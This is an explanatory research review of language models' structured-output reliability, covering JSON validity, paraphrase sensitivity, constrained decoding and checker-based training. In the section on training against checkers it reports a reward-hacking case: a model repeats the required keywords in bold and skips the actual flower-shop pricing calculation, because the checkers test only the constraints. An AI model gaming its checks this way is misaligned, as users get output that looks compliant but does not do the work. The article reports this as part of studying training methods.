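Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without it the overall failure rate drops from 28.2% to 9.3%. It also produced 640 of the 681 fenced replies. Fences account for 60.5% of all failures mainly because of Haiku 4.5. Among the other eight models, they account for only about a sixth.

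Haiku 4.5 is an example of a habit overriding an instruction. All 475 of its first attempts failed, and all began with a code fence, which the prompt had forbidden. After one error message, 165 of the 475 second attempts still had a fence, and after two messages none did. In a smaller test, Verma warned the model in capital letters not to use fences and told it that any reply starting with backticks would be rejected. Haiku 4.5 still used fences in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 49.0% under the ordinary prompt, although the two sets of runs were not matched by question.

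After Verma removed the fences, only 48.0% of the fenced replies were valid. The rest broke another rule, nearly always a length limit. Two models had used fences, and 90.2% of Sonnet 5's fenced replies were otherwise valid, compared with 45.3% of Haiku 4.5's.

The fence also delayed the error about the second fault, a field that was too long. While the reply was fenced, the error message was only that the text was not JSON. Haiku 4.5 eventually produced a valid reply in 451 of 475 steps. In the 24 steps where it ran out of attempts, the same field had been too long from the start, and the model had received an error about its length only once or twice.

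Such failures can be partly due to how the schema was written. Sonnet 4.6 often exceeded limits of 250 or 400 characters, usually by a small margin. When Verma checked the same 178 stored replies against a schema with higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10. Another rule required identifiers to start with a lower-case letter. For an entity whose name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue", a sensible short form that broke the rule because it starts with a digit.

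The models rarely made mistakes with brackets or commas. Verma found no broken JSON inside the 681 fences, and the one "other parsing error" was an empty reply from Sonnet 5, which had apparently used up its token allowance. If each output had 100 structural tokens and errors were independent, as before, zero errors in nearly 4,000 outputs would imply an error rate below one in 100,000 per token. Compounding random errors therefore no longer explain much for these models. The failures came from chat habits, limits that are hard to keep while writing, and unusual rules.

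Newer models did not always do better. Verma saw no fences in 502 attempts by Sonnet 4.6, but they caused 61.2% of the failures of its successor, Sonnet 5. The two models ran with different sampling settings, so a change in training may not be the cause. The study also included no base models, so it can't show directly that tuning led models to add fences.

Verma was also the only person to check the classifier by hand. In a blind check of 100 failures, Verma's labels agreed with it 69% of the time. More than half of the disagreements arose because Verma could not confirm by eye that a text was too long. The choice of schemas limits the results more than this disagreement does, because the classifier applies fixed rules that anyone can rerun on the stored replies and error messages. Pydantic's default settings also convert a number in quotation marks to a plain number, so the study would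 have missed some of the type errors that small models make.

### Valid structure with wrong values

Verma checked whether replies were valid, but not whether the values in them were true. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with a reference answer. The main test used 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages. Smaller tests used 209 scanned documents and 115 recorded meetings, which the models received as text.

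On the Wikipedia records, the median model met the schema 97.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 met it 99.97% of the time. But GLM-4.7, the most accurate model on content, got only 83.0% of the values right, and GPT-5.4 got 82.5%. Only 48.6% of GPT-5.4's replies had every value right. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35", an error that no parser or validator could catch.

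Singh and colleagues conclude that 17% to 31% of values are wrong despite valid structure. The upper figure is misleading because the benchmark counts every value in an invalid reply as wrong. The 31% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, whose rate of compliance with the schema was unusually low, at 85.8%. Among models that complied more than 97% of the time, the range is about 17% to 25%. Dividing GPT-OSS-20B's value score by its compliance rate suggests that about 19% of the values in its valid replies were wrong, close to the figure for GPT-5.

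Even 17% probably overstates the real error rate. The benchmark requires an exact match, so "United States" scores zero when the reference answer is "American", and correct items in a different order also score zero. One example schema includes a free-text field called "reasoning", which would seldom match word for word. A measure that gives credit for shared words gave GPT-5.4 88.7%. The examples of false values show that real errors remain, but the benchmark doesn't show how common they are.

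Structure was less reliable with harder sources. GPT-5.4's compliance fell to 92.0% on the scanned documents and 86.9% on the meetings, whose transcripts averaged about 7,300 tokens. The best value scores fell much further, to 67.2% and 23.7%. Forcing the output to fit the schema changed the value scores on the meetings by only a few points.

The company behind the benchmark includes its own model in the ranking, though not in first place. Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* later extended the comparison to 29 models. Across all three kinds of source, Claude Opus 4.7 met the schema 99.3% of the time, Sonnet 5 98.4% and GPT-5.5 97.8%, but each model got only about 79% of the values right.

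Sonnet 5's 98.4% is far above its 78.6% pass rate on Verma's check. Verma's schemas also limited the length and pattern of many fields, and Verma counted any fenced reply as a failure, which probably explains much of the gap. A validity rate therefore depends on the schema and parser as well as the model, so it can't be carried over to another task.

### How do the newest models do?

The strongest models rarely get JSON syntax wrong. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, GPT-5.6 Sol produced parseable JSON in all 872 of its replies, Kimi K3 in 99.8% and Claude Opus 5 in 98.4%. These figures include replies where the JSON was inside a code fence or in the middle of other text.

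MiniMax-M3, a recent model, often got the content right but the format wrong, the reverse of the usual pattern in Singh and colleagues' results. It returned readable JSON in only 34.2% of its replies, but a simple text search found exactly one verdict in every reply, and 70.1% of those verdicts were correct.

There is less evidence on models released since September 2026. GPT-6 Luna followed a schema in 20 out of 20 requests in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), but the provider enforced the schema. In Fronset's *Schema Filling and Fact Extraction Need Different Models and Checks*, a vendor's own benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.78 for filling in schemas, while the best score for extracting separate facts was GPT-6 Luna's 7.69. These scores measure quality, not how often the output is valid, so they only roughly support the view that content is now harder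 than structure.

A better test of recent models uses a format they could not have been trained on. Huang (2026), in *Shorter Is Not Cheaper*, invented a JSON-based format for animated explanations and described it in the prompt with two worked examples. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each wrote 60 explanations in the new format and 60 as ordinary web pages in HTML and JavaScript.

All 180 web pages were valid on the first attempt. In the new format, the share of valid first attempts was 88% for Opus 5.5, 95% for Sonnet 5.5 and 85% for Haiku 5.5. After the models saw the error messages and had one chance to make repairs, these rates rose to 100%, 100% and 97%. The comparison slightly favours web pages, because browsers tolerate many faults in HTML, while Huang's validator checked every expression before the animation could play.

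The new format contained formulas that looked like JavaScript but allowed much less, and the models' most common error was writing them as real JavaScript. Very few errors were in the JSON itself. A much smaller open model, Qwen3-14B, made the same kinds of errors far more often. Only 13% of its first attempts in the new format were valid, compared with 85% of its web pages.

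## Why can a reworded request break the format but not the answer?

Rewording a request can stop a tuned model from producing usable JSON while its answer stays the same. *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) showed this with an easy task. Eight open tuned models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, sorted 4,000 short news items into World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech.

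Each reply had to be a JSON object with no other text. It had to contain the category, a supporting quotation of 5 to 10 words from the item, and three distinct phrases of one to four words, also copied from the item. The researchers wrote four versions of this request, an original prompt and three paraphrases that should have set the same rules. Every model answered each version three times, with little randomness in the sampling.

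### Same category, broken JSON

The researchers measured the format in three ways. "JSON present" is the share of replies that contain a valid JSON object, even with other text around it. "JSON only" is the share that contain only that object. The third measure also checks the object's fields against the copying and length rules. Many more replies pass this third measure than pass "JSON only", so it must ignore text around the object.

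They measured the answer separately. A program looked for the category in each reply, even in broken JSON, and compared it with the category the model gave under the original prompt. Maiti and Chowdhury call a match semantic agreement. Execution agreement, by contrast, concerns whether both replies carry out the format instructions. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Measure | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
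|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON present | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| JSON only | 13.6% | 4.1% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| All field rules met | 50.3% | 0.7% | 58.0% | 8.1% |
| Same category as original | – | 94.1% | 95.4% | 95.3% |

Under the first and third paraphrases, fewer than a third of the replies contained readable JSON, but about 95% of the categories stayed the same. Chance explains some of the category changes. When Qwen answered the original prompt three times, its category changed for 2.3% of the items.

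In one example, Qwen correctly filed an item about golf's Ryder Cup under Sports. Under the original prompt, it put the three phrases in square brackets, which mark a list in JSON. Under the first paraphrase, it left the brackets out, so a parser can't read the result. The reply to the original prompt also broke a rule, because its quotation, "Riley proves he belongs", is one word too short.

### Did all four prompts set the same rules?

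Qwen may have left out the brackets because the prompt didn't ask for a list, not because the wording changed. The original prompt and the second paraphrase say that the three phrases must form a list. The two prompts under which Qwen failed, the first and third paraphrases, ask for three phrases without mentioning a list, though a programmer would probably assume one anyway.

That explanation does not work for Llama-3-8B, which failed under the second paraphrase and did well under the third:

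| Model | JSON present, original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Same category as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% | 83–94% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% | 20–35% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 97.3% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% | 91–95% |
| LFM2-8B | 97.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 93–94% |
| Falcon3-7B | 96.8% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 95–96% |
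| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 91–93% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 90–96% |

The last four models produced JSON under every wording, so tuned models of this size don't all have Qwen's weakness. They followed the finer rules less reliably. Mistral met all the field rules in only 41% to 44% of its replies, and LFM2's rate fell from 26% under the original prompt to 9% under the third paraphrase. OLMo-3 is a different kind of exception, because its categories varied even when the prompt stayed the same.

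The published rates of execution agreement make the models look more reliable than they were. Mistral's replies to the original prompt and the first paraphrase agreed for 69.6% of the items, although only 43.2% of its original replies met the field rules. The measure must therefore count two replies as agreeing when both break a rule.

The output limit may also have caused some failures, because the software cut every reply off at 150 tokens. Qwen's readable reply about the Ryder Cup is well under half that length, so the limit would matter mainly if a model wrote a long introduction first. Some paraphrases may have prompted such introductions, but Maiti and Chowdhury do not report how many replies reached the limit. The reply with the missing brackets is complete, so the limit can't explain that failure.

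Most replies contained something besides the JSON. Falcon3 never returned JSON alone, though at least 95% of its replies included it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for 37 chat models. Those with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON, but only a few consistently returned nothing else.

### Why the answer is harder to disturb

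The design of Maiti and Chowdhury's task suggests a mechanism, though they do not offer one themselves. The news item, which is identical in all four prompts, determines the category, while only the request specifies the format. A paraphrase therefore changes nearly all the text that indicates the format, but very little of the text the model needs to choose the category.

The format also depends on many more tokens than the category does, so small disturbances add up, and even one uncertain token can be enough to break it. If a model gives an opening bracket a probability of 55% under one prompt and 45% under another, its most probable token may change. If it gives "Sports" a probability of 95%, that can fall by 30 points and "Sports" will still be the most probable choice. If this is right, answers should become less stable as questions get harder and the model's confidence drops.

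### Labels that turn into prose

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, report an even larger loss of format. They wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and gave all 900 prompts to five small models from 2025. Some requests were closed questions, which call for a bare label or a single option. Only about 22% of the replies to reworded closed questions contained the correct label. The other 78% or so fell outside the permitted answers, often as conversational prose. This happened even at temperature zero, which removes randomness from sampling.

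The two shares add up to 100%, leaving none for replies that use a permitted but wrong label. Small models surely choose a wrong label sometimes, so the 78% may include some of those mistakes.

The figure's meaning depends on whether the reworded prompts repeated the instruction to give a bare label. If they did, the models failed to follow it. If they kept only the content of the question, they no longer specified a one-word answer, and a conversational reply is a reasonable guess at what the user wanted. Liu and Meng ask whether models keep to the format "the original task asked for", which could describe either case.

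They also found that the type of task predicted the failures better than the choice of model did. This would make sense if the prompts caused the failures, whereas Maiti and Chowdhury's models reacted very differently to the same paraphrases. The 78% is therefore weak evidence that rewording makes models fail to follow a format they were instructed to use.

### Changing the labels on the options

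Lim and Lim (2026), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 tuned models multiple-choice questions and told them to reply with only the label of the chosen option. They kept the questions and options the same but changed the labels between letters, numbers and Roman numerals. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals, only about half the score with numbers.

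Much of this drop is a failure of format. Lim and Lim accepted only an exact match with the correct label. On a harder version of the test, the models gave a permitted label 98.8% of the time with numbers but only 44.1% with Roman numerals. Many of the other replies were ordinary numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, used a permitted Roman numeral in 9.3% of its replies and an ordinary number in about another 81%. A model that writes "2" instead of "II" has presumably chosen an option but ignored the required label format. It is unknown how many of those numbers matched the right option.

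Lim and Lim then removed the instruction and left only the question and the labelled options. Average accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.9 points when the options were labelled with numbers. With Roman numerals, it fell by 10.8 points, and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 41.6 of its 67.9 points. Without an instruction, models can therefore be poor at inferring an unusual format, which is a reason to be cautious about Liu and Meng's result.

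The researchers also compared five tuned models with their base versions, with and without worked examples. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label styles in only five. All the models ran in a compressed form to save memory, which may have made them less accurate.

### How much of the effect comes from the marking?

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed prompt details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a word like "Passage". They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, in prompts that included worked examples. The median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap for Llama-2-13B was 76 points. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were still sensitive to format.

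In that study, changing the prompt's format appeared to change the answers. Sclar and colleagues mostly took the permitted answer that the model rated most probable, so a model could not fail by replying in prose.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the measured sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are scored. Exact-phrase matching misses correct answers that are worded differently, and the option with the highest probability may differ from the answer a tuned model would write. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompt for each benchmark. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored the most probable option, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge scored the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

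Rule-based marking can also work well. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

This objection applies most directly to Sclar and colleagues' numbers, because they come mainly from the same comparison of probabilities. It also means that Lim and Lim's lower scores don't show that Roman numerals made models worse at answering exam questions. However, exact matching in their study did measure whether models used the label they were told to use.

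The objection hardly affects Maiti and Chowdhury's result, because they already read the categories leniently and the failure they measured was that the parser could not read the reply. An LLM judge would correctly interpret Qwen's three phrases without their brackets, but the software would still get no data.

### Do the answers really stay the same?

Average accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, for example if a rewording corrects ten answers and spoils ten others. Hua and colleagues took 50 questions from each benchmark and had people mark one model's answers to each question under all 12 prompts. The 12 answers were all correct or all wrong for 73% of the questions and mixed for the other 27%.

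Results varied more across prompts on harder questions. Gemma-2-9B's results were the same across all 12 prompts for 86% of the school science questions but only 52% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. This fits the idea that rewording a question doesn't change the answer when the model is confident of it.

LLM judges can also be sensitive to wording. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical scores from a second judge model, but *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found low consistency between judges' verdicts when researchers rephrased the judging instructions.

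Other studies disagree about how stable answers are. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found substantial inconsistencies between answers to strictly filtered paraphrases, even with no randomness in the sampling. *When Format Changes Meaning*, by Kang, Baek and colleagues, found that minor formatting changes also altered GPT-4o's answers. But in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave both versions of a reworded moral scenario the same verdict in at least nine of ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise rate. None of these rewordings were meant to suggest an answer, which would be a separate problem.

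### Stronger models and a fixed rule

Newer models also follow a format less consistently when the request is reworded. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added nine related prompts to each of the 541 in IFEval, the test of explicit constraints. Three were plain rephrasings, and the other six added a requirement or changed the constraint or task. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts. It passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, so in 5.5% it passed the original but failed at least one rephrasing. It passed all ten prompts in 78.4% of cases.

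The drop to 78.4% is less serious than it looks, because requiring several successes lowers any score. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all four in 84.6% of cases and all ten in 65.8%. Its actual scores are higher, which suggests that many failures come from the same difficult tasks.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, avoided the doubts about missing instructions and lenient marking. Every version of their prompt stated the whole rule, and the same program checked every reply. In one test, nine models had to answer short questions in an exact number of words, $N$:

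| Instruction | Replies with the right count |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

Negative wording alone does not explain the differences, because the third instruction is positive and did almost as badly as the fourth. In a related test with 11 models, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain instruction. Human readers agreed on what the instructions required, even where the models' behaviour differed widely.

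Exact word counts are hard for these models however the request is worded, so small changes in wording may matter more here than for an easy format. GPT-5.5 also ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have made it harder for the model to count words before answering. The program checked only the number of words, so the test does not show whether the content of the answers changed.

The wording also affected how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.8 came first under the plain instruction but fifth under "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. Zhan and colleagues found that wording also affected compliance with a strict JSON rule, but in a different direction, so a phrasing that helps with one rule may not help with another.

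## What makes output formats reliable?

Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens while a model writes, works on any model and needs no training. Training a model against a checker makes it produce valid output more often, even without constrained decoding. Both methods make formats more reliable, but neither ensures that the values in the output are true, and asking for a strict format can make a model's answers worse.

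### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding starts from a grammar, a formal description of every permitted output, which software can usually derive from a schema. As the model writes, a parser keeps track of how far the output has got through the grammar. Before each new token, the software finds the set $V$ of tokens that could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

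$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{t \in V} p(t \mid x_{<i})} & \text{if } x_i \in V \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the model's own probability for the token and $q$ is the probability after masking. In the clinic's list of medicines, each dose must be a number, so the mask would block a quotation mark at the start of a dose. If the model gave the quotation mark a probability of 60%, the digit 5 a probability of 30% and other digits 10%, masking would raise the probability of the digit 5 to 75%. A mask would also have prevented the code fences that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept adding against instructions, because a JSON object can't begin with a backtick.

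*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that prompting and training only make an invalid token less probable, whereas a mask makes it impossible. The difference matters in long outputs, where even a tiny error rate per token adds up.

### Why masking distorts the choice of output

A mask guarantees valid tokens, but it doesn't keep the valid outputs in the proportions that the model itself would give them. Suppose a model writes three tokens, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that all eight possible strings are equally likely. The grammar accepts 000 and the four strings that begin with 1. Since the model makes no difference between these five, each should have a probability of 1/5. Masking gives a different result:

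| Valid output | Model's own probability | Probability among valid outputs | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1/8 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 100, 101, 110 and 111 (each) | 1/8 | 1/5 | 1/8 |

Both 0 and 1 can begin a valid string, so the mask blocks neither, and the model starts with 0 half the time. After that, the mask allows only zeros, so those outputs are all 000. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the longer example that this one is based on, in which a string of five zeros gets a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

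The same thing happens with real text. Let $\alpha_i$ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step $i$. The probability of a whole valid output $x$ under masking is then

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\prod_i \alpha_i}$$

For 000, the values of $\alpha$ are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is 1/4, so masking raises the probability of 000 from 1/8 to 1/8 divided by 1/4, or 1/2. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) derives this reweighting and shows that the distortion is large when $\alpha$ is small at many steps. Masking therefore most increases the probability of outputs that the model would probably not have completed without it.

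Masking the tokens that a schema forbids can change what an answer means. Suppose a clinic's schema has a field for the cause of a patient's cough that accepts only "likely lisinopril" or "other". Without a mask, the model would write "likely infection" 70% of the time, "other" 25% and "likely lisinopril" 5%. With the mask, the model still writes "likely" 75% of the time, because that word can begin a permitted value, but then only "lisinopril" may follow. The field therefore names the drug in 75% of cases, although the model originally gave "other" five times the probability of "likely lisinopril".

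An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without a mask, would produce a valid output. In the three-token example, that chance is 1/4 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which restores the correct first-token probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5. For a real grammar, the calculation would have to cover every possible continuation. Generating complete outputs without a mask and discarding the invalid ones also gives the right proportions, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that this is inefficient because a model may need many attempts.

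Özgü and colleagues trained a small add-on model to estimate the correction from the parser's state. Measured by KL divergence, their best versions brought the output distribution roughly four to five times closer to the correct one than plain masking did, and took at most 1.25 times as long. They tested it on logic formulas and database queries, so the gain for JSON may differ.

### What a mask cannot enforce

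Ordinary masking doesn't guarantee that a model will finish its output within the token limit. It allows a token if some valid output could follow, however long that output would be. If the text reaches the limit in the middle of a string, it won't parse. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes a stricter mask that allows only tokens from which the model can still finish within the limit.

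Masks also can't enforce most rules that connect several fields. Suppose the clinic's schema had an extra field for the total daily dose. A mask could require a number there, but an ordinary grammar can't practically check that it equals the dose multiplied by the doses per day. It also can't check that a medicine's end date is later than its start date. Standard JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing two fields either, so a validator would miss both errors unless a programmer wrote a separate test.

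A mask also cannot check a value against its source. It would accept a metformin dose of 5,000 mg or the misleading comment about losartan. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of real requests to extract data from web pages. Three of the researchers took 100 outputs by GPT-5-nano, all of which met their schemas, and compared every value with the web page. They changed 272 of the 858 values, or 32%, removed 44 and added 23. Not all of the 272 were false, because some changes only replaced paraphrases with the page's own words. The outputs were valid because the researchers had discarded those that failed a validator, but a mask would not have checked their truth any better.

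### When a provider rejects the schema

Many companies that sell access to models offer a mode in which developers supply a schema with a request, but these modes don't accept every schema. Brach and colleagues sent 2,761 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this mode, and 1,704 failed to go through as sent. An earlier report of the same run treated such failures as rejected schemas and gave a rejection rate of 62%.

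Most of the failures had nothing to do with the schemas. The researchers had sent 16 requests at a time and exceeded the provider's limit of 20 new grammars per minute, which accounts for 1,459 failures. The provider genuinely rejected 245 schemas, or 18.8% of the 1,301 requests on which it gave a verdict. The rate rose steeply with the schema's score on a measure of structural complexity:

| Complexity score | Accepted | Rejected | Rejection rate |
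|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 211 | 10 | 5% |
| 50–100 | 371 | 16 | 4% |
| 100–200 | 368 | 32 | 8% |
| 200–500 | 100 | 86 | 46% |
| 500–1,000 | 3 | 72 | 96% |
| Over 1,000 | 3 | 29 | 91% |

Of the rejected schemas, 132 (more than half) exceeded limits on size or on the work needed to build the grammar. Another 89 used an unsupported form of the keyword that controls extra fields.

Rejection rates differ between providers. GPT-5.6's provider rejected only three of the same requests, two for invalid schemas and one over content. The researchers had switched off strict enforcement for both models, which may have made acceptance easier. Five of GPT-5.6's 32 replies to requests with the most complex schemas didn't follow them, so its provider may have accepted some schemas without fully enforcing them.

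When Sonnet 4.6's provider accepted a schema, 99.9% of the replies complied with it. For the other requests, the software asked again for JSON without enforcing a schema, and the published totals imply that about 97% of those replies still complied. This model therefore seldom needed enforcement for typical schemas, but older models needed it for complex ones. In the original collection, where GPT-4o-mini wrote 87% of the replies, the share of valid replies fell from 98% to 20% once a schema had seven or more levels of nesting. Developers may therefore be unable to enforce the schemas that weaker models most often get wrong.

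### Training on constraints that a program can check

A model that has learned to follow formats doesn't depend on what a provider accepts. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) asked how well this learning carries over to new rules. They argue that most models have overfitted to the usual test, IFEval, which has only 25 types of constraint. So they built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They also wrote another 29 types for training.

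They tested Tülu 3 8B after each of its original training stages. They then took the version that had been through DPO, the direct form of preference training, and trained it against a much wider set of checkers:

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 12.4 | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| After DPO | 33.5 | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| After DPO and the original checker stage | 34.5 | 82.4 | 28.9 |
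| After DPO and the new checker training | 21.3 | 92.2 | 44.6 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. The score reflects the judge's overall preference, so tone is only part of it.

Preference training nearly tripled Tülu's chat score. It also raised the IFEval score by more than eight points, so it can teach a model to follow explicit rules. But Tülu's training data included synthetic examples made for this skill, and the gain was less than five points when the rules were unfamiliar.

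In the new training, each prompt combined an ordinary request with several constraints. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and separate programs tested the constraints. The reward for an answer was a weighted sum over its $n$ constraints:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the result of check $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. An answer that met four constraints out of five could therefore earn more than one that met three. Training then made the answers with above-average rewards more probable. On IFBench's format constraints, the score rose from 35.2 to 64.3, and on its constraints about words from 7.0 to 48.1.

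The size of the gain doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than preference training, since the data also changed. Pyatkin and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with the same prompts and checkers. For DPO, they paired an answer that met every constraint with one that broke at least one:

| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Tülu | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
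| Supervised Tülu | Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| DPO-trained Tülu | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| DPO-trained Tülu | Reinforcement learning | 89.7 | 30.6 |

Reinforcement learning always scored higher, but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on unfamiliar constraints. No model in this comparison came close to 44.6, so the method alone can't explain that score. The variety of the training data probably matters a great deal, since a larger and more varied set of constraints improved results in other runs. Models did worse when the numbers in the test constraints were outside the training range, for instance when they were trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits below 20.

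IFBench was hard even for leading models in 2025, when Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. That score is a poor guide to how later models perform.

### When a model follows the rules and ignores the question

The new training also lowered Tülu's chat score from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, a trained model was asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The answer had to include certain keywords, meet a minimum length and highlight some text. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never attempted the calculation. This earned a reward because the checkers tested only the constraints.

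Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a reward model, which scores how well an answer responds to the request. If $V$ is the reward from the checkers and $S$ is the reward model's score, the combined reward $F$ is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 was roughly the reward model's average score. With this reward, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6 and the IFEval score was 86.1. The researchers call the loss in instruction following slight, which is fair for IFEval but not for IFBench. The IFBench score was only 30, so about three quarters of the gain on unfamiliar constraints had disappeared. The runs may have differed in length, which could explain some of that loss.

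They also trained the base Qwen-2.5-7B directly against the checkers, letting it reason before answering. It scored 53.7 on IFBench, the highest of any model in their main comparison, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2. A model can therefore learn to follow formal constraints and still be a very poor assistant. Preference training can also make a model a much better-liked assistant with little effect on how well it follows unfamiliar constraints.

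### Training on schemas

Constraints such as word counts are only loosely related to the schemas that software uses. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on JSON itself. They gathered about 40,000 schemas, mostly much more deeply nested than the clinic's, and tested three skills on schemas held back from training. One was meeting a complex schema. Another was obeying rules written in words inside the schema, such as encoding a phrase in a particular way. The third was placing a string of special characters in a field with the correct backslashes. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

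| Skill | Before | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex schemas | 64.3% | 74.6% | 90.5% |
| Rules stated in words | 33.1% | 46.6% | 78.7% |
| Special characters | 12.0% | 60.6% | 69.9% |
| Overall | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |

The middle column shows that examples can teach structure as well as tone, which contradicts the strong form of the claim about tuning. Supervised tuning raised the overall rate by 24 points because its examples contained the relevant structure. The largest gain was in special characters, where the rules for backslashes are the same in every schema. Complex schemas, whose requirements change with every request, improved by only about ten points. This fits the earlier account of why repeated patterns are easy to learn.

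Supervised tuning on real extraction requests had a similar effect in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*. Brach and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-1.7B on GPT-5-nano's valid outputs. The share of the model's outputs that were valid JSON hardly changed, at just over 95%, but the share that met the schema rose from 79.5% to 91.7%. Some of the test material overlapped with the training set, but on 100 examples without any overlap, the trained model still met the schema 90% of the time.

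Reinforcement learning has a practical advantage for complex schemas, because a validator can score an output even when there is no correct example to copy. Lu and colleagues could not produce enough valid examples for their hardest schemas. Their validator also gave partial credit according to how much of an output was correct. A model that almost never succeeds learns little from an all-or-nothing test.

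In short trial runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, an all-or-nothing reward raised the score from 28.5% to 31.2%, and partial credit raised it to 35.6%. Letting the model write a comment with its reasoning before each field raised it to 44.9%. Standard JSON doesn't allow comments, so software would have to remove them before parsing the output.

The two trained columns aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because the runs used different data. Reinforcement learning also didn't always score higher. On a test of calling software tools through JSON, it beat supervised tuning for the 8-billion-parameter model (70.1% to 52.7%) but not for the smaller one (57.0% to 64.1%). The supervised data included about 50,000 tool-calling examples, which may explain the smaller model's result.

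Developers can also combine masking with training. *GrammarRL* (2026) applies the mask as the model generates outputs during reinforcement learning and rewards each complete output. In principle, the model can then learn to avoid openings from which the mask would force it into a bad answer.

### Does asking for JSON make answers worse?

Even a reliable format isn't worth using if it makes the answers less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) started a long dispute by reporting that models reason worse when they must answer in a structured format. Many researchers suspected that the distortion from masking caused the decline.

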